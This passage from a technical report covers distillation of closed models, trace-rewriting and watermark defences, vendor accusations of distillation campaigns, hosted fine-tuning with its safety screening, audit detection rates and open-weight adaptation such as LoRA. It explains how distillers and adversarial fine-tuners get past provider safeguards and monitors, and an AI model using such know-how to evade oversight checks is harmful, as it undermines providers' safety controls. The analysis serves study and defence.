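| Strong helper and GPT-5.4 mini | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |

With the strong helper, GPT-5.4 mini added almost nothing. It raised Qwen's maths score by 3.8 points, left its exam score unchanged, and lowered both of Llama's scores. Anyone who wanted a better student could have trained it on R1's public traces without using OpenAI's model. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these tests, so the student had little to gain from the closed model.

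The weak helper gives a better test. Training on its traces alone lowered Qwen's exam score to 19.7%. Adding GPT-5.4 mini raised the score to 31.6%, and Zhang and colleagues cite this rise, but most of it recovered the earlier loss. Compared with the untrained Qwen, the gain is 3.3 points on the exam and 2.0 in maths. Llama gained 0.2 points on the exam and 6.2 in maths, though the weak helper alone would also have produced the maths gain. Both students lost about three points in coding.

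The weak helper solved 81.4% of the maths problems and 32.6% of the exam questions, more than either student it helped to train, so a user who already had the helper would have got better results by using it directly.

The experiments on R1 give the clearest evidence that hidden traces can leak, because they allow a comparison with the real traces. When Zhang and colleagues hid R1's traces and used the weak helper, Qwen's exam score rose to 36.3%, a gain about half as large as the one from the real traces. When they also hid the summaries, the score rose only to 29.7%. For Llama, the substitute did as well as the real traces when summaries were available and gave no gain when they weren't. Withholding the summaries too may therefore protect a provider considerably more, but its customers then get no account of how the model reached its answer.

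Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a gain without summaries in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*. They used a different helper and only the final answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to train a student with 1.5 billion weights. It scored 8.93 points higher on grade-school maths and 6.40 points higher on competition maths than a student trained directly on the answers. The competition maths gain amounts to 32 problems out of 500, in a single run. Training on answers alone can make a student worse, so these gains may overstate the improvement over the untrained model.

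None of these experiments tests the case that worries providers most, where the closed model is far better than every model with public traces. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to help most in that case. They paid $173 for 10,000 replies from GPT-5.4 mini, so the price is unlikely to stop others from trying.

### Altering the traces that customers read

Providers could also show a detailed reasoning trace but make it less useful for training. In PART, a method from Ding and colleagues, a small model rewrites each trace by removing remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moving each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that supports it.

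The loss explains the first change. These remarks contain no mathematics, but the student assigns them low probability, so each one produces a large correction during training. Ding and colleagues found that the remarks' probabilities stayed below average throughout. "Wait" may also mark the places where the teacher rechecks its work, in which case a student that never learns to write it would check less often.

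The second change trains the student to state a conclusion before working it out. The model then has to produce the conclusion without the intermediate text that would have helped it get there. People handle this order easily; mathematicians, for example, often state a lemma before proving it.

PART reduced the score of a student model with 32 billion weights on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, from 54.17% to 46.88%, a loss of about two of the 30 questions. Anyone who wanted a model good at maths would probably still have trained this one.

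Rewriting the traces had little downside for honest customers. It added about 4% to the computing needed. Ding and colleagues showed pairs of traces to 31 people, most of whom found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries. They didn't test whether readers could find an error as easily in the rewritten traces.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, call PART's effect on students limited and look for a stronger one. They require a rewriting method to meet two conditions:

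Acc(student, original traces) − Acc(student, rewritten traces) > δ

Acc(teacher) − Acc(teacher, rewritten traces) ≤ ε

Acc is accuracy on test questions, δ is large and ε is small. The student should get much worse while the teacher's replies stay nearly as good.

Their most effective method has a second language model rewrite the traces under a written instruction. Software proposes many versions of the instruction, trains small test students on the traces each version produces, and keeps the version that makes the students perform worst. This reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's replies stayed at least as accurate as before. Earlier defences had made the teacher noticeably worse.

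Stronger student models lost more accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest that capable models learn the corrupted reasoning better. If that is right, a person who reads a trace to learn how to solve a problem might also learn the corrupted reasoning. The accuracy figures wouldn't show this, because they depend on the final answer.

The same technique can add a watermark. The rewriting model inserts an arbitrary association between two phrases into the traces, and a student trained on them learns it. The provider can later send the first phrase to a suspect model and check whether the second comes back. Ma and colleagues report almost no false alarms. The watermark lets the provider detect distillation afterwards but not prevent it, and detection works only if outsiders can query the student.

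Zhang and colleagues used only answers and summaries, not traces, so neither kind of trace rewriting would have affected their student models. A provider that alters only its traces may therefore stop the simplest form of distillation but not more elaborate ones.

### What Anthropic says it found

So far the student models have been small, and the researchers have published their scores. The largest reported cases of distillation are accusations by companies against their competitors. The figures for these cases come from the accusers, and outsiders can't check them because only the provider can see its own traffic.

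In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the collection also broke its terms of service. It accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique, which large developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

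In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and much larger numbers.

| Company | Period | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
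| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes an earlier accusation against Alibaba that put the number at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

An exchange also doesn't always produce text for a student model to imitate. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude partly to grade answers, which produces only a score for the student model's own attempts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises Anthropic's allegation that in some later exchanges, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and trained on the replies. If the allegation is true, the two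 companies sent an American company messages, some of them sensitive, from customers who thought they were using a Chinese model.

Anthropic says it used technical records to trace the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, and that other firms corroborated some of its findings. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

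Even when a provider catches a campaign this early, it can't delete the replies the other company has already saved or control the student model.

Anthropic also argues that its safeguards don't carry over to the student. The training loss allows a student to learn refusals, but only if the training text contains them, and whoever chooses that text decides whether to include them.

### The American advisory and the replies

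The US government made similar accusations on 8 September 2026. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also alleges that distillation is at the core of how these companies develop models.

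Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models that DeepSeek used includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out in early 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These errors are a reason not to rely on the lists, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

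The agencies recommend that American developers watch for unusual accounts and usage, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. The last recommendation resembles trace rewriting, but it adds a risk that honest customers mistaken for distillers may get worse answers without ever finding out, whereas they would notice being blocked and could complain.

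China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It said American firms had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, accused the US of double standards, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in a commercial matter, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

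The ministry is right that American companies distil models too, as Anthropic also says. The comparison with Chinese open-weight models is weaker, because their developers chose to publish them, and each model's terms determine how its outputs may be used. The ministry also doesn't address the alleged fraudulent accounts in its reply, at least as Xinhua reported it.

*China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded by crediting China's progress to its own science and technology.

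The companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, which could not immediately reach StepFun, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Alibaba also did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's September report.

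The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student models improved, even if every figure is accurate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged". It argues that a lab with no training process of its own for a skill can gain a great deal from a small amount of data from the best model. It describes most distillation as more mundane, with a language model cleaning and refining data the lab already has. Several models could do that work, so losing access to one would be an inconvenience.

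### Blocking the collection

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Z.ai, which Anthropic named as one of the distillers, did not immediately respond.

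The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of safeguard. Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract that data, and penalises persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic as a result.

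The claim is plausible but narrower than it may appear. It covers reasoning traces but not final answers, which Claude still has to give to every customer. It is also based only on the extraction that Anthropic detects, so undetected distillation would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

Even a safeguard that stops 99% of a very large collection could leave enough data to be useful. If the same reduction of 90% to 99% applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would be left. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000. The comparison is rough, because improving a leading model takes far more data than improving a small student, and the reduction was measured in tokens, not exchanges.

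Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a company that sends 100,000 honest requests a day could have up to 100 blocked. For most customers that would be a nuisance. Those who legitimately ask for detailed reasoning, such as teachers and people who test models, may be blocked more often than average.

In February, Anthropic also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had exploited those programmes most often. Like higher prices, such checks probably burden a student more than a large company.

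### Image models trained on closed generators' pictures

Distillation works for image models in much the same way. The user collects prompts and finished pictures, and trains an open-weight generator on the pairs. An autoregressive student uses the loss given above, with pieces of the picture in place of words. A diffusion student trains on the teacher's pictures as it would on real ones, by minimising the average of

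‖ε − ε̂(*x*ₜ, *t*, *q*)‖²

which is the squared difference between the added noise and the student's prediction of it. The user needs none of the teacher's intermediate images, because she adds the noise herself. A provider can hide a reasoning trace and still give a useful answer, but it can't withhold the finished picture from a paying customer.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) published *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, a dataset of about 45,000 pictures that GPT-4o made from text prompts and 46,000 that it made from a text prompt and another picture. They used it to fine-tune Janus-Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek that could produce pictures from text but could not edit them. After six hours of training on eight chips, the new model, Janus-4o, could also edit pictures, whereas the language models trained on closed models' outputs in 2023 had not gained new abilities.

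*GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with more than 1.5 million sets of an original picture, an instruction and an edited picture. The researchers took three existing collections and had GPT-4o redo the edits. After training on this data, FLUX.1 Kontext, an open-weight editing model, scored 7.24 out of 10 on one editing benchmark and 3.80 out of 5 on another. GPT-4o scored about 7.5 and 4.2. Both benchmarks commonly use an OpenAI model as the judge, which may give higher scores to pictures that resemble OpenAI's own.

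The 91,000 pictures in ShareGPT-4o-Image would cost $3,640 and take about 13 days to generate at the imaginary service from the section on diffusion models, which charges four cents per image and allows five a minute. A set of 1.5 million would cost $60,000 and take about seven months. But once someone has published such a dataset, others can use it without paying for the images or waiting for them to be generated.

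The American agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling several models, including image generators. They list Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana as separate models, although Nano Banana is the popular name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They report no image counts or scores, so the two public datasets are better evidence of what a student model can learn from a closed image generator.

Distillation also helps a user when a company offers only a button for random faces. She can't submit a latent, so she can't edit those faces with the methods in the second section. But at one press a second, she can collect 30,000 faces, as many as CelebA-HQ contains, in a little over eight hours. She could then train her own face generator on them in about a week on eight chips. She would have its weights and latents, so she could make its faces smile or age. They would not be the company's faces, and they would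 probably look somewhat less real. If the company's generator never produces tilted heads, hers probably wouldn't either.

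## Fine-tuning a model that stays on the provider's servers

Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer train the provider's own model on her examples and use the result through the API. The provider keeps the weights and can withdraw the trained version. Distillation would give the customer weights of her own, but usually a weaker model.

### From examples to a custom model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* and Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describe much the same procedure:

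1. The customer writes example prompts with the replies she wants and uploads them in a file. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.
2. The provider scans the file for harmful content and may reject it.
3. The provider trains the model on the examples. The customer can choose how many times the software goes through the data and how large its steps are.
4. The provider tests the trained model and blocks it if it gives too many harmful answers.
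5. If the model passes, the customer receives its name, which she puts in her API requests in place of the standard model's name.

In OpenAI's sample job, training on 1,700 tokens took about 15 minutes. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the data, in case the final pass made it memorise the examples. The customer can use any of these copies but can't download them.

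The provider also decides which models customers can train and how. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists three methods besides the one above. Vision fine-tuning adds pictures to the prompts. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement fine-tuning can get expensive, so Microsoft pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000. The customer can resume the job, but Microsoft sets no further cost limit.

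A customer could instead put her examples in the prompt, and OpenAI recommends trying this before fine-tuning. But a prompt has limited room, and she pays for the examples again with every request. At $1 per million tokens, including fifty examples of 200 tokens each would cost $10,000 over a million requests, though discounts for repeated input would reduce this. A fine-tuned model doesn't need examples in the prompt, and a small fine-tuned model may do the job of a larger, more expensive model. Microsoft reports that the electronic signature company Docusign more than halved its cost per document this way, though Microsoft has an interest in advertising such results.

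Fine-tuning also doesn't require token probabilities, and in the Llama 2 maths experiment it worked much better than proxy-tuning. It is therefore the most effective way to change a closed model's behaviour for a use the provider permits.

### Teaching an image generator a new subject

The counterpart for image models is personalisation. A customer uploads perhaps twenty pictures of her dog, and the provider trains an adapter that links the dog to a made-up word. She can then use that word in prompts to generate pictures of the dog on a beach or in a spacesuit. Training minimises the same squared error as distillation, but on her photographs instead of another model's pictures.

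She could also upload a photograph with each request, as described in the section on diffusion models. But training lets the model learn from many pictures, so it can draw the dog from angles that no single photograph shows. Because the adapter is on the provider's servers, she can use it only with the models and settings the provider supports.

Pictures are harder to screen than text in one respect, because a filter can't tell whether the person shown has consented. Twenty ordinary photographs of a woman would pass a filter for nudity or violence even if she never agreed to let a stranger make new pictures of her. A provider that wants to know has to ask for proof of consent or check the pictures people make afterwards.

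OpenAI's vision fine-tuning trains a language model to interpret pictures, for instance to classify them. OpenAI's list of models that customers can train includes no image generators. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's image models and to Black Forest Labs' FLUX models, but its June 2026 schedule for fine-tuned models includes only language models.

### Screening the data and the trained model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when every example in the training data looks harmless. Providers therefore check both the data and the model.

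Microsoft's guide, written when GPT-4o was its newest model for fine-tuning, describes checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the training file contains such material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. After training, software simulates conversations with the model and measures how often it produces harmful content. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have customized Microsoft's ordinary content filters.

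The safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which OpenAI tests a customer's model, including illicit advice, propaganda and sexual content involving minors. Each has its own pass mark, and OpenAI tells the customer which ones her model failed. This feedback helps an honest customer correct her data, but it could also help a dishonest one adjust hers until the model passes. Each attempt does give OpenAI another chance to notice her.

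Some legitimate projects need the material that these filters screen for. A company that wants a model to recognise hate speech has to train it on hate speech, and Microsoft's filter may reject the file.

Neither guide gives an error rate. OpenAI publishes scores for its general moderation classifier, which may not be the one it uses on training files. Each score summarises how many harmful texts the classifier finds and how many of the texts it flags are harmful, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.747 for illicit advice. They depend on how common harmful texts are in the test set, so they can't be converted into a rate of wrongly rejected training files.

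The best available figures come from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), which had Claude Sonnet 4 audit fine-tuned models before release. Claude could read the training data, query the model before and after training, and run safety tests, and it gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers used OpenAI's service to make eight harmful models, all of which got past its existing defences, and five harmless ones. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many audits of harmful models raised an alarm when the threshold score was set to allow false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models.

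| What the auditor could do | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Query both models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Query both models, read the data and adapt the safety test to it | 47.7% |
| Use every tool | 56.2% |

Reading the fine-tuning data and testing the model work much better together, because the data show an auditor what to test for. A provider that relies on a fixed safety test can miss a harmful model that an auditor would find by reading the training examples.

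The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on a single false alarm. Each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-positive rate means one wrong alarm. Raising the threshold to remove that alarm lowers the detection rate with all the tools to 6.2%. The auditor in the fourth row has a detection rate of 45.3% under the same condition, so a provider might reasonably prefer it. The five harmless models were also difficult cases, and Egler and colleagues attribute some of the errors to models that had unintentionally become less safe.

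Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms if harmful jobs are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 jobs are harmful. At the rates in the last row, the auditor would flag 56 of the harmful jobs and 99 harmless ones. If only 10 jobs were harmful, it would flag five or six of them and about 100 harmless ones. A provider could have people review the flagged jobs, but blocking all of them automatically would mostly affect honest customers.

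The same model may also pass one test and fail the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models, made from two base models and two datasets, and found that fine-tuning made safety scores less consistent. An OpenAI customer described the practical effect in the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. The same dataset, settings and random seed that had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a harmless file as unsafe without explaining why. These two customers' accounts don't show how often such errors happen.

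After release, the provider can still filter the model's answers and shut the model down if someone misuses it.

### Offsite-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on the provider's servers requires the customer to hand over her data, which a hospital or a bank may not be allowed to do. In *Offsite-Tuning* (2023), Xiao, Lin and Han proposed a way to fine-tune a model when its owner won't share the weights and the customer won't share the data.

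A language model consists of many layers, each of which passes its output to the next. The owner divides them into the first few layers *A*₁, a long middle part *E*, and the last few layers *A*₂. It then makes a smaller stand-in *E*\* for the middle, mainly by leaving out some of the layers. The rest works as follows:

1. The owner sends the customer *A*₁, *E*\* and *A*₂.
2. The customer trains *A*₁ and *A*₂ on her data and leaves *E*\* unchanged. The trained layers, *A*₁′ and *A*₂′, are the adapter. (Here the adapter replaces existing layers instead of adding new ones.)
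3. She sends the adapter back, and the owner connects it to the real middle part, which gives *A*₁′ → *E* → *A*₂′.

The adapter has never been connected to *E*, so the method works only if *E*\* behaves enough like *E*. The full model with the adapter should also clearly outperform the stand-in with the adapter. Otherwise the customer has no reason to send the adapter back, because she already holds a model that is just as good.

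These two requirements conflict because a more accurate stand-in produces a better adapter but reveals more of the model. Suppose a model has 32 layers of equal size, and the owner sends two from each end and eight of the 28 in the middle. The customer then holds 12 of the 32 layers, or more than a third of their total weights.

Xiao, Lin and Han reported that offsite-tuning achieved accuracy comparable to full fine-tuning, while training 6.5 times as fast and using 5.6 times less memory. They tested it on models with public weights and at most about seven billion parameters. The closed models of 2026 are much larger, and their owners have far more to lose by giving away a third of the layers. OpenAI does not list offsite-tuning among its fine-tuning methods.

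A provider that never sees the training data can't inspect it, and inspecting the data was what helped Egler and colleagues' auditor most. The provider can still test the finished model, and it can monitor requests if it hosts the model.

### Who still offers hosted fine-tuning

OpenAI has been withdrawing its fine-tuning service in stages. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and, from 2 July, to existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Microsoft hosts many of the same models on its own cloud service, Foundry, and is keeping them longer. The table combines OpenAI's published dates with Microsoft's June schedule.

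| Host | Base models | Who can still train them | When fine-tuned versions end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | Nobody | 23 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 | October 2027 |
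| Microsoft | GPT-5 (reinforcement fine-tuning only) | Customers whom Microsoft invites | Not listed |

The models in the table are old. OpenAI recommends that customers who lose GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o move to GPT-6 Luna, which isn't on its list of models for fine-tuning. These customers have to use prompts to get the behaviour they want. A newer model may follow instructions well enough for this to work, at least for tone and format.

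Google still offers hosted fine-tuning, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains. Its newest models have been slower to become available for fine-tuning. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a forum thread from before June 2026, a customer with a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro complained that no Gemini 3 model could yet replace it.

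Microsoft and Google will also fine-tune open-weight models for their customers. Microsoft added fine-tuning for Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3B in late 2025, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* gives Llama 3.1 as an example.

### When the provider ends the model

A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 at OpenAI on the last permitted day, 6 January 2027, will be able to use the resulting model for eight days before OpenAI shuts it down. OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice instead of the usual six. Its *Deprecations* page doesn't say whether the safety and compliance exception to the usual notice applies here. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which they must arrange with its sales team.

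The customer doesn't have the weights, so she can't move her model to Microsoft, even though Microsoft serves the same base model. She would have to upload her examples there and train again. According to Microsoft's June schedule, new customers could train GPT-4.1 only until 14 October 2026, the day OpenAI gave notice, so anyone who waited for the notice before looking for another host was probably too late.

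Customers on Microsoft's service have fared better so far. In February 2026, Microsoft promised in a blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, and by June it had extended this to October. Hundreds of customers use them, according to the post. But Microsoft made that decision, and a customer with too little business to influence it can only hope for another extension.

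Customers may not know whether their fine-tuned models will keep working. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, someone who runs a commercial service on a fine-tuned Gemini model had to ask on a forum whether it would stop working when Google retired the base model on 17 October 2026. The date in the earlier thread was 17 June. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asked whether the money spent on training would be wasted.

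When a provider retires a model, a customer who fine-tuned it still has her training examples, which often cost more to prepare than the training itself, and she can use them to fine-tune another model. She loses the most if her task depended on an ability that only the retired model had, or if she needs the same behaviour for years, as with a medical product that a regulator has approved or an experiment that other researchers want to repeat. Solaiman and colleagues list access to an unchanging version as an advantage of running a model locally.

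The provider's ability to shut down a fine-tuned model is useful when that model turns out to be dangerous. But the provider can do this without retiring the base model, which ends every version built on it, including those no one has misused.

Using an open-weight base model removes much of the customer's dependence on the provider, even if Google or Microsoft does the training. If the host stops offering the model, the customer can download the same base weights and repeat the training on other hardware. This should produce much the same model, which no provider can retire.

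## Modifying a model from downloaded weights

Someone with a model's weights can use every method described so far, usually in a simpler form and with better results. They can also change the model permanently, combine it with other models and give the result away. The developer is not involved and often never finds out.

### What weights add

Many of the earlier methods work around something the provider withholds. The table compares them with what a user can do once she has the weights.

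| Route | Without the weights | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise | Estimate gradients with a proxy trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures | Compute the exact gradient |
| Sampling process | Generate many images and keep the best | Correct the image between steps, or copy internal features from another picture |
| Token probabilities | See the top 20 at most, on some models | See and change every score at every position |
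| Outputs | Train a second, usually weaker model on the replies | Use the original model |
| Fine-tuning | Submit data for approval and rent the result | Train on any data and keep the result |

Users who have a model's weights can also overcome limits that no choice of input could. For example, no latent could make PGGAN generate a head tilted towards the shoulder, but users can collect photographs of tilted heads and continue training the model on them.

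Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running a model can easily switch off filtering software that the developer published with the weights.

### Training a small adapter

Fine-tuning all of a large model's weights takes much more memory than running the model, because the training software keeps several extra numbers for every weight it changes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory because it trains far fewer numbers. People now use it for both language and image models.

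Most of a network's weights are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that multiply the values passing through a layer. Full fine-tuning changes a matrix *W*₀ into *W*₀ + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* contains as many numbers as *W*₀ itself. LoRA leaves *W*₀ alone and builds the change from two thin matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The user picks the rank *r*, which is usually small, and the constant α, which sets the strength of the change.

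A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* and *A* have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter for this matrix has 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as the matrix itself.

However, the adapter's rank limits the changes it can make. At rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row, so every row of *BA* is a multiple of *A*. If *B* contains 1 and 2 and *A* contains 3 and −1, the rows of *BA* are (3, −1) and (6, −2). No rank-1 adapter could change the first row by (3, −1) and the second by (0, 5). A higher rank allows more varied changes, and at full rank LoRA can do roughly what full fine-tuning does.

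Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change, and their results support this. On a standard set of language tests, a model with 125 million weights averaged 87.2 with a LoRA adapter of 0.3 million numbers and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. A model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 91.3 with LoRA and 91.1 with full fine-tuning. These results show that LoRA loses little on tasks like these. The differences are too small to show that it is better, since the scores for full fine-tuning came from earlier papers.

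The savings were largest on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Hu and colleagues worked at Microsoft and could train GPT-3 directly, which outsiders couldn't. By adapting two matrices in each layer at rank 4, they cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. If Llama 3.1 405B benefited in the same proportion, fine-tuning it would take about 950 gigabytes instead of 3.25 terabytes, or twelve H100 chips instead of more than forty. Most hobbyists still don't have that much hardware, but they would need about as much just to run the model at full precision.

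Training starts with *B* set to zero, so *BA* is also zero and the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, the user can compute *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA* once and store the result as an ordinary matrix, so the modified model runs as fast as the original. Or she can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes this way, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

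A 35-megabyte adapter is small enough to attach to some emails. Anyone who already has the base model needs only the adapter to reproduce the change, so a new behaviour can spread much more easily than the model itself.

### Adding a control to an image model

Ctrl-X, described in the section on diffusion models, copies layout from another picture without any training. ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in 2023, trains an addition to the model that accepts one kind of picture as a guide, such as a sketch, a human pose or a depth map. (A depth map records how far each part of a scene is from the camera.)

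ControlNet keeps the original network fixed and makes a second, trainable copy of about half of it. The copy receives the guide picture *c* and adds its output to the original's. For a block of the network *F* with input *x*, and a trainable copy *F*′, the output becomes

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *Z*₂(*F*′(*x* + *Z*₁(*c*)))

*Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are simple connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at first, and the model produces exactly the same images as before. Without these layers, the untrained addition would feed noise into a working network.

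A layer whose weights are all zero can still learn. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w*, its output changes at the rate *x* as *w* changes, even when *w* is zero. The first training step can therefore move the weights of *Z*₂ away from zero, and the rest of the addition starts to learn after that. LoRA, which starts with *B* at zero, can learn for the same reason.

The ControlNet paper compares one of its add-ons for Stable Diffusion with a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that Stability AI had trained to follow depth maps. Stability AI's version used more than 12 million pictures and thousands of hours on a cluster of data-centre chips. The ControlNet used 200,000 pictures and five days on one high-end gaming card, and people could barely tell the two models' pictures apart. An outsider could add this control with one computer only because Stability AI had already done the more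 expensive work of training the base model and had published its weights.

### Teaching an image model a new subject

A user with the weights can also personalise an image model on her own machine, for example to depict her dog, without uploading any photographs. Two methods from 2022 require only a handful of pictures.

Textual Inversion, by Gal and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged. A text-to-image model turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, and Textual Inversion finds a list for a made-up word. It starts with the list for an ordinary word such as "dog" and uses gradients to adjust the numbers until prompts with the made-up word reproduce a given set of photographs. The result takes up a few kilobytes. Because the network stays the same, the method can only find a description of something the model could already draw, and it often misses fine details.

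DreamBooth, by Ruiz and colleagues at Google, fine-tunes the network itself to connect a rare word with the subject. This usually gives a closer likeness, but a model trained on five pictures of one dog may start to draw that dog whenever someone asks for any dog. To prevent this, the original model first generates pictures of dogs in general, and training uses both sets:

loss = error on her dog + λ × error on other dogs

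A larger λ protects the model's general idea of a dog more strongly.

| Method | What training changes | Pictures | Training reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | The numbers for one new word | 3 to 5 | About two hours on two V100 chips |
| DreamBooth | The image network | 3 to 5 | About five minutes on one A100 chip |
| ControlNet | An added copy of about half the network | 200,000 in the depth test | Five days on one RTX 3090 Ti card |

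People have since combined DreamBooth's training procedure with LoRA adapters, which avoids saving a new copy of the whole model for every dog. In early 2025, Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, listed more than 3,000 variants of the Flux image models, almost 1,000 of them tagged as LoRA. Newer editing models such as FLUX.1 Kontext accept a photograph along with the prompt, so a user who needs only one or two pictures of her dog may not have to train anything.

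LoRA works on almost any network built from matrices, but an adapter file normally works only with the base model it was trained for. When a better base model comes out, users have to retrain their adapters or keep using the old model.

### Merging and copying

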